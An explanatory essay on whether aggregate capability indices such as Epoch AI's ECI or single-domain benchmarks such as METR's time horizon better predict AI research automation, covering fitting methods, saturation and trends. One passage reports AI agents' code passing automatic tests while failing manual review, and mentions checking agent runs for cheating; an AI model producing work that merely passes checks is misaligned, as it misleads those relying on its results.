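# Aggregate capability indices and single-domain benchmarks as predictors of AI research automation

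## What is to be predicted, and what counts as a predictor

AI research automation is the use of AI systems, in place of people, to do AI research and development, from writing code to choosing experiments. The leading AI companies pursue it openly. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expects to have an automated AI researcher by 2028. Much of the interest comes from a possible feedback loop, in which AI systems find improvements that make the next AI systems better at finding improvements. Such a loop could make both useful and dangerous capabilities arrive sooner, and it could leave fewer people who understand how the systems were developed.

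Outsiders cannot observe AI research automation directly because it happens inside a handful of companies, so they look for a measure that tracks it. Some use an aggregate capability index, which combines a model's results on benchmarks from many domains into one score. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), maintained by the research group Epoch AI. Others use a single-domain benchmark, which tests one kind of work, here software and machine-learning engineering. The most cited measure of this kind is the time horizon, from the nonprofit evaluator METR. It is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human.

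Which number predicts better depends on what it is supposed to predict, and people use the word "automation" for several different things.

### What AI research consists of

Chan and colleagues break AI research into stages. Researchers first come up with an idea worth testing, perhaps about why a model misbehaves or which training technique might help. They then design the experiment, which means writing and debugging code and collecting data. Running the experiment can be as easy as starting a program, but a large training run uses many machines, and somebody has to watch it for signs of failure. Finally, the researchers analyse the results, which inform the next ideas. The work also includes a few expensive decisions, such as which research agenda to back and which model to train at full scale.

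*When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Claude's developer Anthropic, divides the same activities into engineering and research. Engineering is writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing the training. Research is deciding which experiments to run, interpreting them and choosing what to try next. AI has advanced very unevenly across the two. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Yet Anthropic reported large gaps between Claude and people in choosing goals. Forecasters call this skill research taste, which covers setting directions, selecting experiments and learning from them.

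### Four outcomes with one name

In September 2026, Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) reported Anthropic's figure for the share of that work Claude leads. Seven weeks later, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that the company was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year before. The share of work Claude leads and the speed of development are different quantities, and there are two more to distinguish from them.

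Campbell's 26% is a share of tasks, so it depends on what counts as a task. The figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, where the company tried to count how much of all AI research and development is done by AI. Claude wrote a far higher share, more than 80%, of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase as of May 2026, but coding is only one part of AI research and development. Neither share measures how much AI speeds up the work. If AI writes most of the code and people then spend their days checking it, the share is high but the speedup may be small.

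Labour uplift is how many times faster people get their work done with AI than without it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compares a tenfold uplift to a time warp in which every researcher lives through ten days for each day outside. This would increase output much more than hiring ten times as many people, because ten people working in parallel produce well under ten times the output of one. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic research staff was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

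"Faster" is also ambiguous. In a survey of AI use at work, METR (2026) asked separately about speed, the difference in how long tasks take, and value, meaning what a team or its leadership would care about. Speed can increase more than value when people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. METR's own staff do this. As an example, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, mentions a tool that draws all the dependencies between the tasks in a project. AI might build such a tool twenty times faster than a person could while barely advancing the research.

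Progress speed-up, the quantity behind the Scripps story, is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than they did in a stated earlier period. AI's own contribution needs a separate estimate, since a company can also speed up by buying more chips. The story is based on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR put the pace at about double but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used these figures in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to derive a speed-up due to AI of 1.7 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders largely have to trust the split between AI and other causes.

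Milestones let forecasters predict a date for a gradual change. The AI Futures Project, Lifland and colleagues' forecasting group, uses two relevant milestones. An Automated Coder exists when a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs. A Superhuman AI Researcher exists when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI. Both definitions are based on what a company would give up, which avoids arguments over percentages of tasks, but they don't describe the changes that occur before the milestones are reached. METR (2026) reviewed the AI research section of an Anthropic risk report and objected, among other things, that the argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. Published figures suggest that Anthropic was roughly in this position in autumn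 2026, when Claude led about a quarter of the research work, progress had about doubled, and the Superhuman AI Researcher was still a forecast.

### From a test score to the pace of progress

People who make forecasts from a benchmark usually infer that a model with a high score can do research tasks, that this ability lets researchers work faster, and that their faster work makes AI capabilities improve faster. Each of these inferences can fail, for different reasons.

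A high score may not carry over to research tasks, because the tests leave out some of the skills research requires. Chan and colleagues found that current evaluations mostly cover software engineering, with little on generating or choosing ideas. Real projects also have vaguer goals and messier feedback, and they need coordination with other projects. Even within software, METR (2025) found that an AI agent's code for a small set of real programming tasks often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed a manual review. Models have improved greatly since that early 2025 study, so the result is no guide to today's failure rate, but it does show that unfinished work can score well. Chan and colleagues conclude that scores can show that automation is getting closer, but not how far away it is.

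Even if a model can do the tasks, whether people work faster depends on the work it does not do. Suppose AI makes coding instantaneous for a researcher who spends half their time on it. If each piece of code still requires a fixed amount of thinking, writing and discussion, the researcher can at most double their output, because the other half of the job takes as long as before. Kwa considers this limiting case and rejects it for Anthropic, because the company's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and a strict bottleneck would have limited the increase to a factor of two. The inference is sound if the new code resembles the old, which Kwa admits is uncertain. Even so, Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as quickly as Claude writes it. In METR's early-2025 trial, experienced developers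 took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, but believed it had made them faster.

Doubling researchers' productivity does not double the pace of progress. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and thinking faster does not give them more chips. Ideas also get harder to find as people use up the easy ones, so a company needs ever more research effort to keep the same pace. Kwa guesses that overall research speed doubles at a labour uplift of around 3.5 times, while Cotra thinks that sustaining the doubling METR found may take an uplift of about ten times. They model progress differently, but both put the required uplift well above two times.

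### Forecasting automation and detecting it

A capability score can be used to forecast when an Automated Coder will arrive or to detect whether AI is already speeding up research. A measure needs different properties for each use, and much of the disagreement over indices and benchmarks comes from people who have different uses in mind.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is a clear case of forecasting. It starts from the upward trend in METR's coding time horizon and a guess about how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need. It then adjusts the trend for factors such as slower growth in computing power and help from AI itself. The guess is the main weakness, because even a trend that fits past data well doesn't show how long the horizon must be before a company could do without its programmers.

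METR's work at Anthropic was meant to detect whether AI progress had sped up. The only measurement METR could publish from it was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI with internal benchmarks and unreleased models added, and the question was whether the AECI had begun to climb more steeply. Forecasts of automation use a model's score to judge whether it might be able to do a researcher's job, while detection uses scores to track how quickly the models produced by research are improving. If they are improving faster, progress has sped up, regardless of which parts of researchers' daily work the tests leave out.

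That avoids much of the chain but has limitations. A steeper line is evidence of acceleration only if a point represents about as much improvement at the top of the scale as it does lower down. The steeper line also doesn't identify the cause, which could be AI or more chips. And the evidence comes late, because better research affects the index only after it has gone into a model that someone can test.

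Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) says that trends in the ECI are "very useful for detecting" an acceleration, whereas a comprehensive suite of AI research benchmarks would be a leading indicator of automation. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at RAND want more effort to go into detection than forecasters usually give it. They recommend monitoring that can detect sudden breaks as well as extrapolate trends, and would rather combine several imperfect signals than wait for a definitive one.

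### How many tests, and how many domains

Choosing between an aggregate index and a single-domain benchmark means deciding how many tests go into the score and how many domains those tests cover, and these can be decided separately. A score depends less on the quirks of any one test as more tests are added, while adding domains changes which skills it reflects.

In an analysis of whether AI capabilities had accelerated, Epoch AI compared the ECI and METR's time horizon with an index that it had built from several mathematics benchmarks. That last one is an aggregate index and a single-domain measure at once. The time horizon is awkward in another way, since it combines many tasks of very different lengths, nearly all of them from software. The main measures fall out like this:

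| Measure | What goes into it | Domains |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | One test: fixing reported bugs in open-source software | One |
| CORE-Bench | One test: rerunning the code and data behind published papers | One |
| METR's time horizon | One suite of many tasks, short to long | One, largely software |
| Epoch AI's mathematics index | Several benchmarks | One |
| Remote Labor Index | One test: real projects from freelancing platforms, graded by people | Many |
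| ECI | Many public benchmarks | Many |
| AECI | Many benchmarks, including Anthropic's internal ones | Many |

The suite of AI research benchmarks that Epoch AI has in mind would, like the mathematics index, cover one domain with many tests. But AI research is hard to treat as a single domain. Epoch AI points out that automating it may take a wide range of capabilities, so a suite that covered the work properly might have to test much more than programming.

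### What would make a measure good

Construct validity, a term from the study of tests, is the degree to which a test measures what its users say it measures. The written exam for a driving licence has construct validity as a test of the rules of the road but mostly lacks it as a test of driving. SWE-bench may also lack it if people treat it as a test of research ability.

Predictive validity is the degree to which a score forecasts a separately measured outcome. The number of books in a child's home helps predict the child's marks at school, even though it doesn't measure anything the child can do. Similarly, an index full of law and biology questions could forecast AI research automation without containing any AI research. Testing this requires records of the outcome, which are scarce. Sarma and colleagues say the field lacks resolved forecasts against which to calibrate its methods.

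A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. Models went from scoring in the low single digits on SWE-bench to saturating it in two years. The time horizon has the same problem. METR found that Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure without writing new tasks.

There are three competing views on how to predict the automation of AI research. Supporters of an aggregate index think that AI research draws on so many abilities that a score pooled from many domains tracks its automation better than any narrow test. Supporters of single-domain benchmarks think that tasks resembling the work itself, in software and machine learning, give the best warning of when AI will take it over. A third group trusts neither and wants to measure the work inside the companies. Researchers at Georgetown University's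 Center for Security and Emerging Technology took a similar position in *When AI Builds AI*, where they judged the existing evidence, including benchmarks, insufficient for measuring or forecasting automated AI research.

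## The case for an aggregate index

Supporters of an aggregate index point out that a single benchmark can only distinguish between models within a limited range of ability. Epoch AI finds that single benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Very hard benchmarks can't distinguish between weaker models. GPT-2 was much more capable than the original GPT, but both would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems.

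*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for joining many benchmarks into one long scale. Its authors came from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, and Google DeepMind funded the work. The ECI applies this method to a set of results that Epoch AI keeps adding to.

### How the index works

The method adapts item response theory, which testing researchers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Every model has one number, its capability C. Every benchmark has two, a difficulty D and a slope a. The score to expect from a model on a benchmark is then

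expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

If C equals D, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50%. The score approaches 100% as C rises above D and approaches zero as C falls below it, which gives an S-shaped curve called a logistic function. The slope sets how steep the S is. When a benchmark's questions are about equally hard, models go from failing most of them to passing most of them within a short range of C, so the slope is high.

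Take two invented benchmarks, both with a slope of 4. The older one has a difficulty of 1 and the newer one a difficulty of 2.1. Five models, each 0.55 units more capable than the last, would score as follows:

| Capability C | Older benchmark (D = 1) | Newer benchmark (D = 2.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 50% | 1% |
| 1.55 | 90% | 10% |
| 2.10 | 99% | 50% |
| 2.65 | 99.9% | 90% |
| 3.20 | 99.98% | 99% |

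Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, so the rows could represent the best models of successive years. Their score on the older benchmark rises by 40 percentage points in the first year, 9 in the second and less than one in the third. Anyone watching only that benchmark would conclude that progress had almost stopped, although C rose by the same amount every year.

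In practice, researchers start with only the scores and must estimate C, D and a from them. Models tested on both benchmarks link the two. In the example, the second model's 90% puts it 0.55 units above the older benchmark's difficulty, and its 10% puts it 0.55 units below the newer one's, so the newer benchmark is 1.1 units harder. Models tested on only one of the two benchmarks can then be placed on the same scale. This calculation assumes that both slopes are known. If the newer benchmark's slope must also be estimated, at least two shared models with different scores are needed. Chains of such links connect WinoGrande, a common-sense test from 2019, to FrontierMath, even though no single model gets an informative score on both.

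Real scores never fit the curves exactly, so Ho and colleagues looked for the closest overall fit to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They started with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. A standard program then adjusted all the numbers together to minimize the squared gaps between expected and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. This usually takes a few seconds. The calculation doesn't use release dates or training compute, so the steady rise of the best models over time is a finding rather than an assumption.

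The scores don't determine the scale's zero or unit, so someone has to choose them. The formula uses only the difference between C and D, so adding 100 to every capability and difficulty leaves expected scores unchanged. Doubling all of them and halving every slope also leaves expected scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues set the scale by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the public index, Epoch AI instead puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, at its medium reasoning setting, at 150. Only the differences between models' ECI values are therefore informative.

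Slopes look much smaller on this stretched scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML has a slope of 0.08. A model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI and about 35 to do the same on WeirdML. ARC-AGI therefore separates models of similar ability better, but it saturates sooner.

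In November 2026 Epoch AI changed how it estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes behind the ECI. Álvarez and Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, kept the formula but replaced the single best fit with a range of plausible values for each. Epoch AI now publishes the average of each model's range as its ECI, along with an interval that has a 90% chance of containing the true value if the assumptions hold. The new method also gives the probability that one model is more capable than another. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put this probability at 72% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra over Claude Opus 5.5 and 99% for GPT-6 Astra over Claude Fable 5.1. The change moved scores by only about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4.

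Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, 2026, holds the record at 174, five points above the previous high, set by GPT-6 Astra. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so five points equals roughly four months of progress. Bogaart and colleagues noted that the new record was above the trend but called it "just one data point".

Published scores also change later, because every new result enters the same joint calculation. Lee gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, three points below its November score. The three-point difference is more than half of Fable 5.2's lead.

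### Why its supporters prefer it

A pooled score depends less on the quirks of any one benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of the bug-fixing test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall capability would suggest and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, where models have to recognise places from images, Gemini models did better than expected and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues took this as weak evidence that Anthropic works harder on code and Google DeepMind on images. Using either benchmark alone would distort the comparison of which company was ahead.

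To see how much the trend depended on particular benchmarks, Ho and colleagues repeated the calculation 100 times, each time leaving out a random selection. The median rate of progress was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as with the full list, and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64. So no single benchmark produces the trend. But because a random subset has roughly the same mix of subjects as the full list, the test can't show what would happen with a different mix.

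An aggregate index can also be used to compare several generations of models. When models saturate one benchmark, Epoch AI can add a harder one and continue the same series, and the scale has no maximum. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* for July 2026, GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, whereas no later model had stayed ahead for much more than three months. Ho and colleagues estimate that GPT-5 was a larger advance on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3, about 1 unit on their scale against 0.6, contrary to a common impression. They suggest that people noticed the later advance less because many intermediate models came out between GPT-4 and GPT-5, though they warn that the estimates for models before 2023 rest on little data.

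Few models have been tested on every benchmark, and the method doesn't require them to be. With 179 models and 38 benchmarks there are 6,802 possible scores, and Ho and colleagues had about a fifth of them. The method is cheap because nobody had to run new evaluations or ask people to vote on answers. AI companies can also adapt it to their own models and tests. Anthropic has done so with the AECI, and *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists an "OpenAI Epoch Capabilities Index" among the contents of OpenAI's latest system card, the safety document that accompanies a model.

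The most important reason to use an aggregate index to predict AI research automation is its breadth. Research takes many skills besides programming, and if abilities in different domains rise together, a broad score provides some information even about skills nobody has tested. The scores do rise together. Across 15 benchmarks with enough models in common, Epoch AI found an average rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean every benchmark ranked the models in the same order.

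How far this argument reaches depends on why the scores are correlated. If they reflect a common underlying ability, the index should also predict research skills that no benchmark covers. But Epoch AI raises the possibility that companies work on many domains separately to make sure every release improves in each of them. The correlation would then result from the companies' priorities. It would be little help in predicting a skill they had not worked on, and it could weaken if a company put most of its effort into automating its own research.

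The breadth of skills that research requires is also a better reason to test many skills than to combine their scores. If full automation can't happen until the slowest of the necessary skills catches up, a forecaster needs to know which one is lagging. An aggregate score can keep rising while that skill doesn't improve.

Finally, a long scale makes changes in the pace of progress visible. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, came out in September 2024. Epoch AI calculated that the best ECI score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. A benchmark that saturates in two years is poorly suited to this comparison because it has hardly any useful range on at least one side of the change.

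A drawback of the index is that its scores are abstract. In the discussion under *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a reader pointed out that METR's time horizon has a concrete meaning because it is measured in hours of expert work. An ECI of 174 can't be translated in this way. Epoch AI partly makes up for this with a chart of the expected score on each benchmark at any given ECI, but people still have to guess what those benchmark scores mean for work.

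### An index with fixed weights

The Intelligence Index, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, is a simpler index that averages benchmark scores using weights the firm sets in advance. The firm builds more specialised indices the same way, and its *Capability Indexes Methodology* lists their weights. The Engineering Index, for example, takes 30% of its score from recall of engineering knowledge, 20% each from science and reasoning, and 15% each from coding and longer office-style tasks. *Pham_Truong_Dat's Shortform* (ptd, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.6 on the Intelligence Index and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62.1.

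An average is easy to check because anyone with the component scores can recompute it, and a model's score doesn't change when other models are tested. But an average has a ceiling. With equal weights, the five models in the invented example above would average 26%, 50%, 74%, 95% and 99%, rising evenly at first and then flattening as both benchmarks saturate. The firm then has to replace them with harder tests, after which a score of 60 no longer means what it did before. An average also needs a result from every model on every component.

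The ECI calculation determines how much weight each benchmark gets. A benchmark has the most influence on the estimates for models whose capability is near its difficulty, particularly if its slope is high. WinoGrande has almost no influence on the estimate for a 2026 model, because any plausible capability would predict nearly the same WinoGrande score. Epoch AI can therefore keep old benchmarks to anchor the early part of the scale without holding down the scores of new models.

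Neither index includes cost in its score, although a company that wants thousands of AI researchers will care about cost. In ptd's figures, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 2.5 points below Fable 5.2 at less than a sixth of the cost. Ho and colleagues list speed and price among the things their capability scores leave out.

### Who chooses the benchmarks

Fitted weights still depend on human choices about which benchmarks to include and how finely to divide them. Ho and colleagues give the example of splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty, which doubles its influence without changing the questions. They could avoid this by using results on individual questions, as item response theory normally does, but for many benchmarks only the overall score is available.

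Epoch AI generally looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used, according to its *FAQ*. It adds older ones to cover a wider range of difficulty. Scores must fall between 0 and 1, which excludes leaderboards that rank models by head-to-head contests. The selection also depends heavily on which tests people have built. Ho and colleagues think their list leans towards mathematics and reasoning. The general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI had to bring in 34 more to build a cybersecurity index.

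The index's benchmarks look like an odd basis for predicting AI research automation. The 38 in the original paper include one for creative writing and one for recognising countries, while WeirdML is the only one devoted to machine learning. Several others test software engineering, but none tests whether a model can choose a good research direction. How well the index predicts research automation therefore depends on how strongly performance is correlated across domains.

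The list of benchmarks also changes. Epoch AI's *Overview* counts 41, and seven new ones began to feed into the index in July 2026. Additions are necessary to keep models from reaching the top of the scale, but they mean that the hardest part of the scale always depends on recent choices about what to test. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the tests are not independent of the models they measure, because people design new tests around what current models can't yet do.

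### Best scores and missing scores

When a model had several results on one benchmark because testers used different prompts, tools or amounts of computing power, Ho and colleagues kept the highest. This is reasonable for measuring what a model can do when people use it well, but it favours models that people test often. Suppose a model's results average 60%, with a standard deviation of three percentage points. The best of five results will then average about 63.5%. This would inflate the model's apparent capability by about 0.7 ECI points on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, and by about 1.8 on one with WeirdML's. The effect is small next to a yearly gain of 14 points, but it could determine which of two closely matched models ranks higher.

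Selective reporting could do more damage, because it wouldn't be random. Developers can publish the results that flatter their models and omit the others. To counter this, Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself and collects results from independent leaderboards, both of which include good and bad scores. This helps with benchmarks that a developer leaves out, but less so when a developer and an independent tester report different scores on the same benchmark, if the index uses the higher one. Ho and colleagues also checked whether models looked better on benchmarks that the companies report than on those they don't. The difference was 0.12 units, about a fifth of a year's progress, and could have arisen by chance.

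Gaps in the data are a bigger problem at the top of the scale, where people most want an answer. The newest benchmarks have few results, mostly from models that did badly on them. Low scores fall on the flat bottom of the S-curve, where it is hard to tell a difficult benchmark from an extremely difficult one. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the hardest benchmarks for this reason. On easier benchmarks, the best models are on the flat top of the curve. *A benchmark is a sensor* shows the effect with a simplified version of the index. A score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath would place a model at an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, while a score of 95% would place it at 176 ± 4.

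Epoch AI guards against this by including a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. Models that qualify keep their other scores, including perfect ones. No finite capability produces a score of exactly 100% on a logistic curve, so Epoch AI treats a perfect score as 99.9%. Tim H (2026) objected in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the results depend on this choice. With ARC-AGI's difficulty and slope, the formula gives an ECI of about 178 for a score of 99.9% alone and about 167 for 99%. The actual effect will be smaller than 11 points because a model's other results pull the estimate towards a sensible value. The older method was less sensitive to the choice because it minimised gaps between scores, and the gap between 99% and 99.9% is tiny. The new method assumes that results become less noisy near 0% and 100%, so small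 differences there count for more.

### One number for many abilities

Ho and colleagues say that a single number can't capture a model's abilities, but they used one to see how well the simplest version would work. It worked fairly well, with expected scores accounting for about 81% of the variation in actual scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* rebuilds the index with four abilities instead of one, so the method doesn't depend on a single dimension.

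An aggregate index could understate the capability of the models that matter most for AI research automation. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI even if it is very capable in its own field. A company that trained a model only to do machine-learning research could therefore make a lot of progress towards automation with a mediocre score. This problem has stayed mostly hypothetical because the companies' best models have so far been general ones.

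The distances on the scale also depend on the assumption of a logistic curve. Epoch AI intends a gain of 10 points to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but the curve determines which gains count as equal. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it predicted the scores about as well, so the data don't show that the logistic curve is the right one. The choice of curve matters little for ranking models, but more for claims that progress has sped up.

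### Indices for one domain

Epoch AI mainly responds to complaints about the choice of benchmarks by letting people choose their own. It publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and an online tool for designing others. Its *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the mathematics and software indices keep the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimate each model's capability from its results in that domain alone. A model with a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics ECI of 160 does as well on mathematics as expected of a model with a general ECI of 160.

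The choice of domain can change which model is ahead. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index, but Lee found that Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software engineering. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports a longer pattern, in which Claude models of most generations have done better on software than their general scores would suggest. Someone who used the general index to find which company has the best model for writing research code would pick the wrong company. At 14 points a year, however, a three-point gap amounts to less than three months of progress.

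That comparison can't show whether software skills in general are improving faster than other skills. The domain indices take their difficulties and slopes from the general index, so they all rise at the same overall pace by construction. Epoch AI warns against using them to compare long-term trends between domains, though they can show a one-off jump or a company's models moving ahead in one field. Forecasters of AI research automation would most like to know whether software ability is steadily improving faster than other abilities, but the software index would not show this. Fitting a new index to software benchmarks alone would avoid relying on the general index's difficulties and slopes, if enough models had taken the same tests, but its units would no longer be comparable with the general index's.

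## The case for a benchmark of software and research tasks

For its time horizon, METR judges a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person, regardless of how AI models do on other tests. Epoch AI's software index instead takes its difficulties from a general index. The case for the time horizon and similar tests is that the closer a test is to AI research, the less a forecaster has to infer from the score.

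### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, all marked by computer. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking which of four files is most likely to contain a password. Another 97, which take between a minute and about 30 hours, come from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task is to make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster. The other seven are eight-hour machine-learning research problems from a benchmark called RE-Bench.

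To time the tasks, METR pays professionals to do most of them as quickly as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the AI. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours would give a length of two hours. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.

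METR then connects the model to a scaffold, which is software that lets it use tools and work through many steps. The model attempts each task six times, up to a limit on time and on the amount of text it can process. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. That leaves a success rate for every task, and METR fits a curve to these rates:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

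Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and b sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The curve has the same S-shape as the one behind the ECI, but Epoch AI estimates a benchmark's difficulty from AI scores, while METR measures a task's difficulty by human working time.

The part of the formula multiplied by b is easiest to understand through log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. At a 50% success rate the ratio is one and the log-odds are 0. At 80% there are four successes for every failure, and the log-odds are about 1.39. Each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds by b. Take an invented model with a 50% horizon of four hours and a b of 0.7:

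| Length of task for a person | Log-odds | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 2.1 | 89% |
| 1 hour | 1.4 | 80% |
| 2 hours | 0.7 | 67% |
| 4 hours | 0 | 50% |
| 8 hours | −0.7 | 33% |
| 16 hours | −1.4 | 20% |

The ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons depends only on b. When b is 0.7, raising the success rate from 50% to 80% takes 1.39 / 0.7, or about two, halvings of task length, so the 80% horizon is about a quarter of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter, which corresponds to a b of about 0.6. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports a much larger gap for Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of 14 hours at 50% and one hour at 80%, which implies a b of less than 0.4. A company that needs dependable agents would get much less out of that model than it would expect from the 50% horizon.

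METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, which might seem more relevant to replacing people. Measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could change the estimate a lot.

A model can also succeed consistently on some tasks about as long as its 50% horizon and fail consistently on others. METR looked at how GPT-5, which then had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company could automate the tasks on which a model always succeeds if it could identify them in advance.

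The horizon measures how long tasks take a person, though people often misread it as the time an AI can keep working. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. Stringing short tasks together does not make a long one. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the previous ones.

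### From minutes to more than a day

When Kwa and colleagues published the method in March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They extended that trend and expected AI to reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) revised the measure using a larger suite of 228 tasks, 31 of them at least eight hours long, up from 14. Only five of those 31 have human timings, and the rest rely on estimates. The doubling time measured from 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but the doubling time measured from 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Part of that change came from the choice of tasks. On the new suite, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the measured growth between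 them faster. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

Within weeks, the best models had nearly saturated the larger suite too, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), so METR needed longer tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

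| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| Best public models, on the new tasks | by November 2026 | up to 27 hours |

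The first four values come from the January revision. The value for Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) and has a wide margin of error because it is near the top of the suite's range.

At the original rate of one doubling every seven months, the one-hour horizon of February 2025 would have reached about eight hours by November 2026, so growth has clearly been faster than that. It is less clear that growth sped up again during 2026. A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is longer than the 89 days that the January revision gave for models released since 2024, although the two figures come from different tasks. Epoch AI finds that horizon growth became 40% faster in October 2024, soon after the first reasoning models came out.

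METR's time horizon curve assumes that every doubling of task length is an equal step in difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and used data from 228 tasks and 26 AIs to estimate how difficulty changes with length. Difficulty hardly changed between two and 30 minutes, and rose almost steadily elsewhere. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through this easier range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so some of the growth in those two years may be due to the tasks. This can't explain the later growth from one hour to 27 hours.

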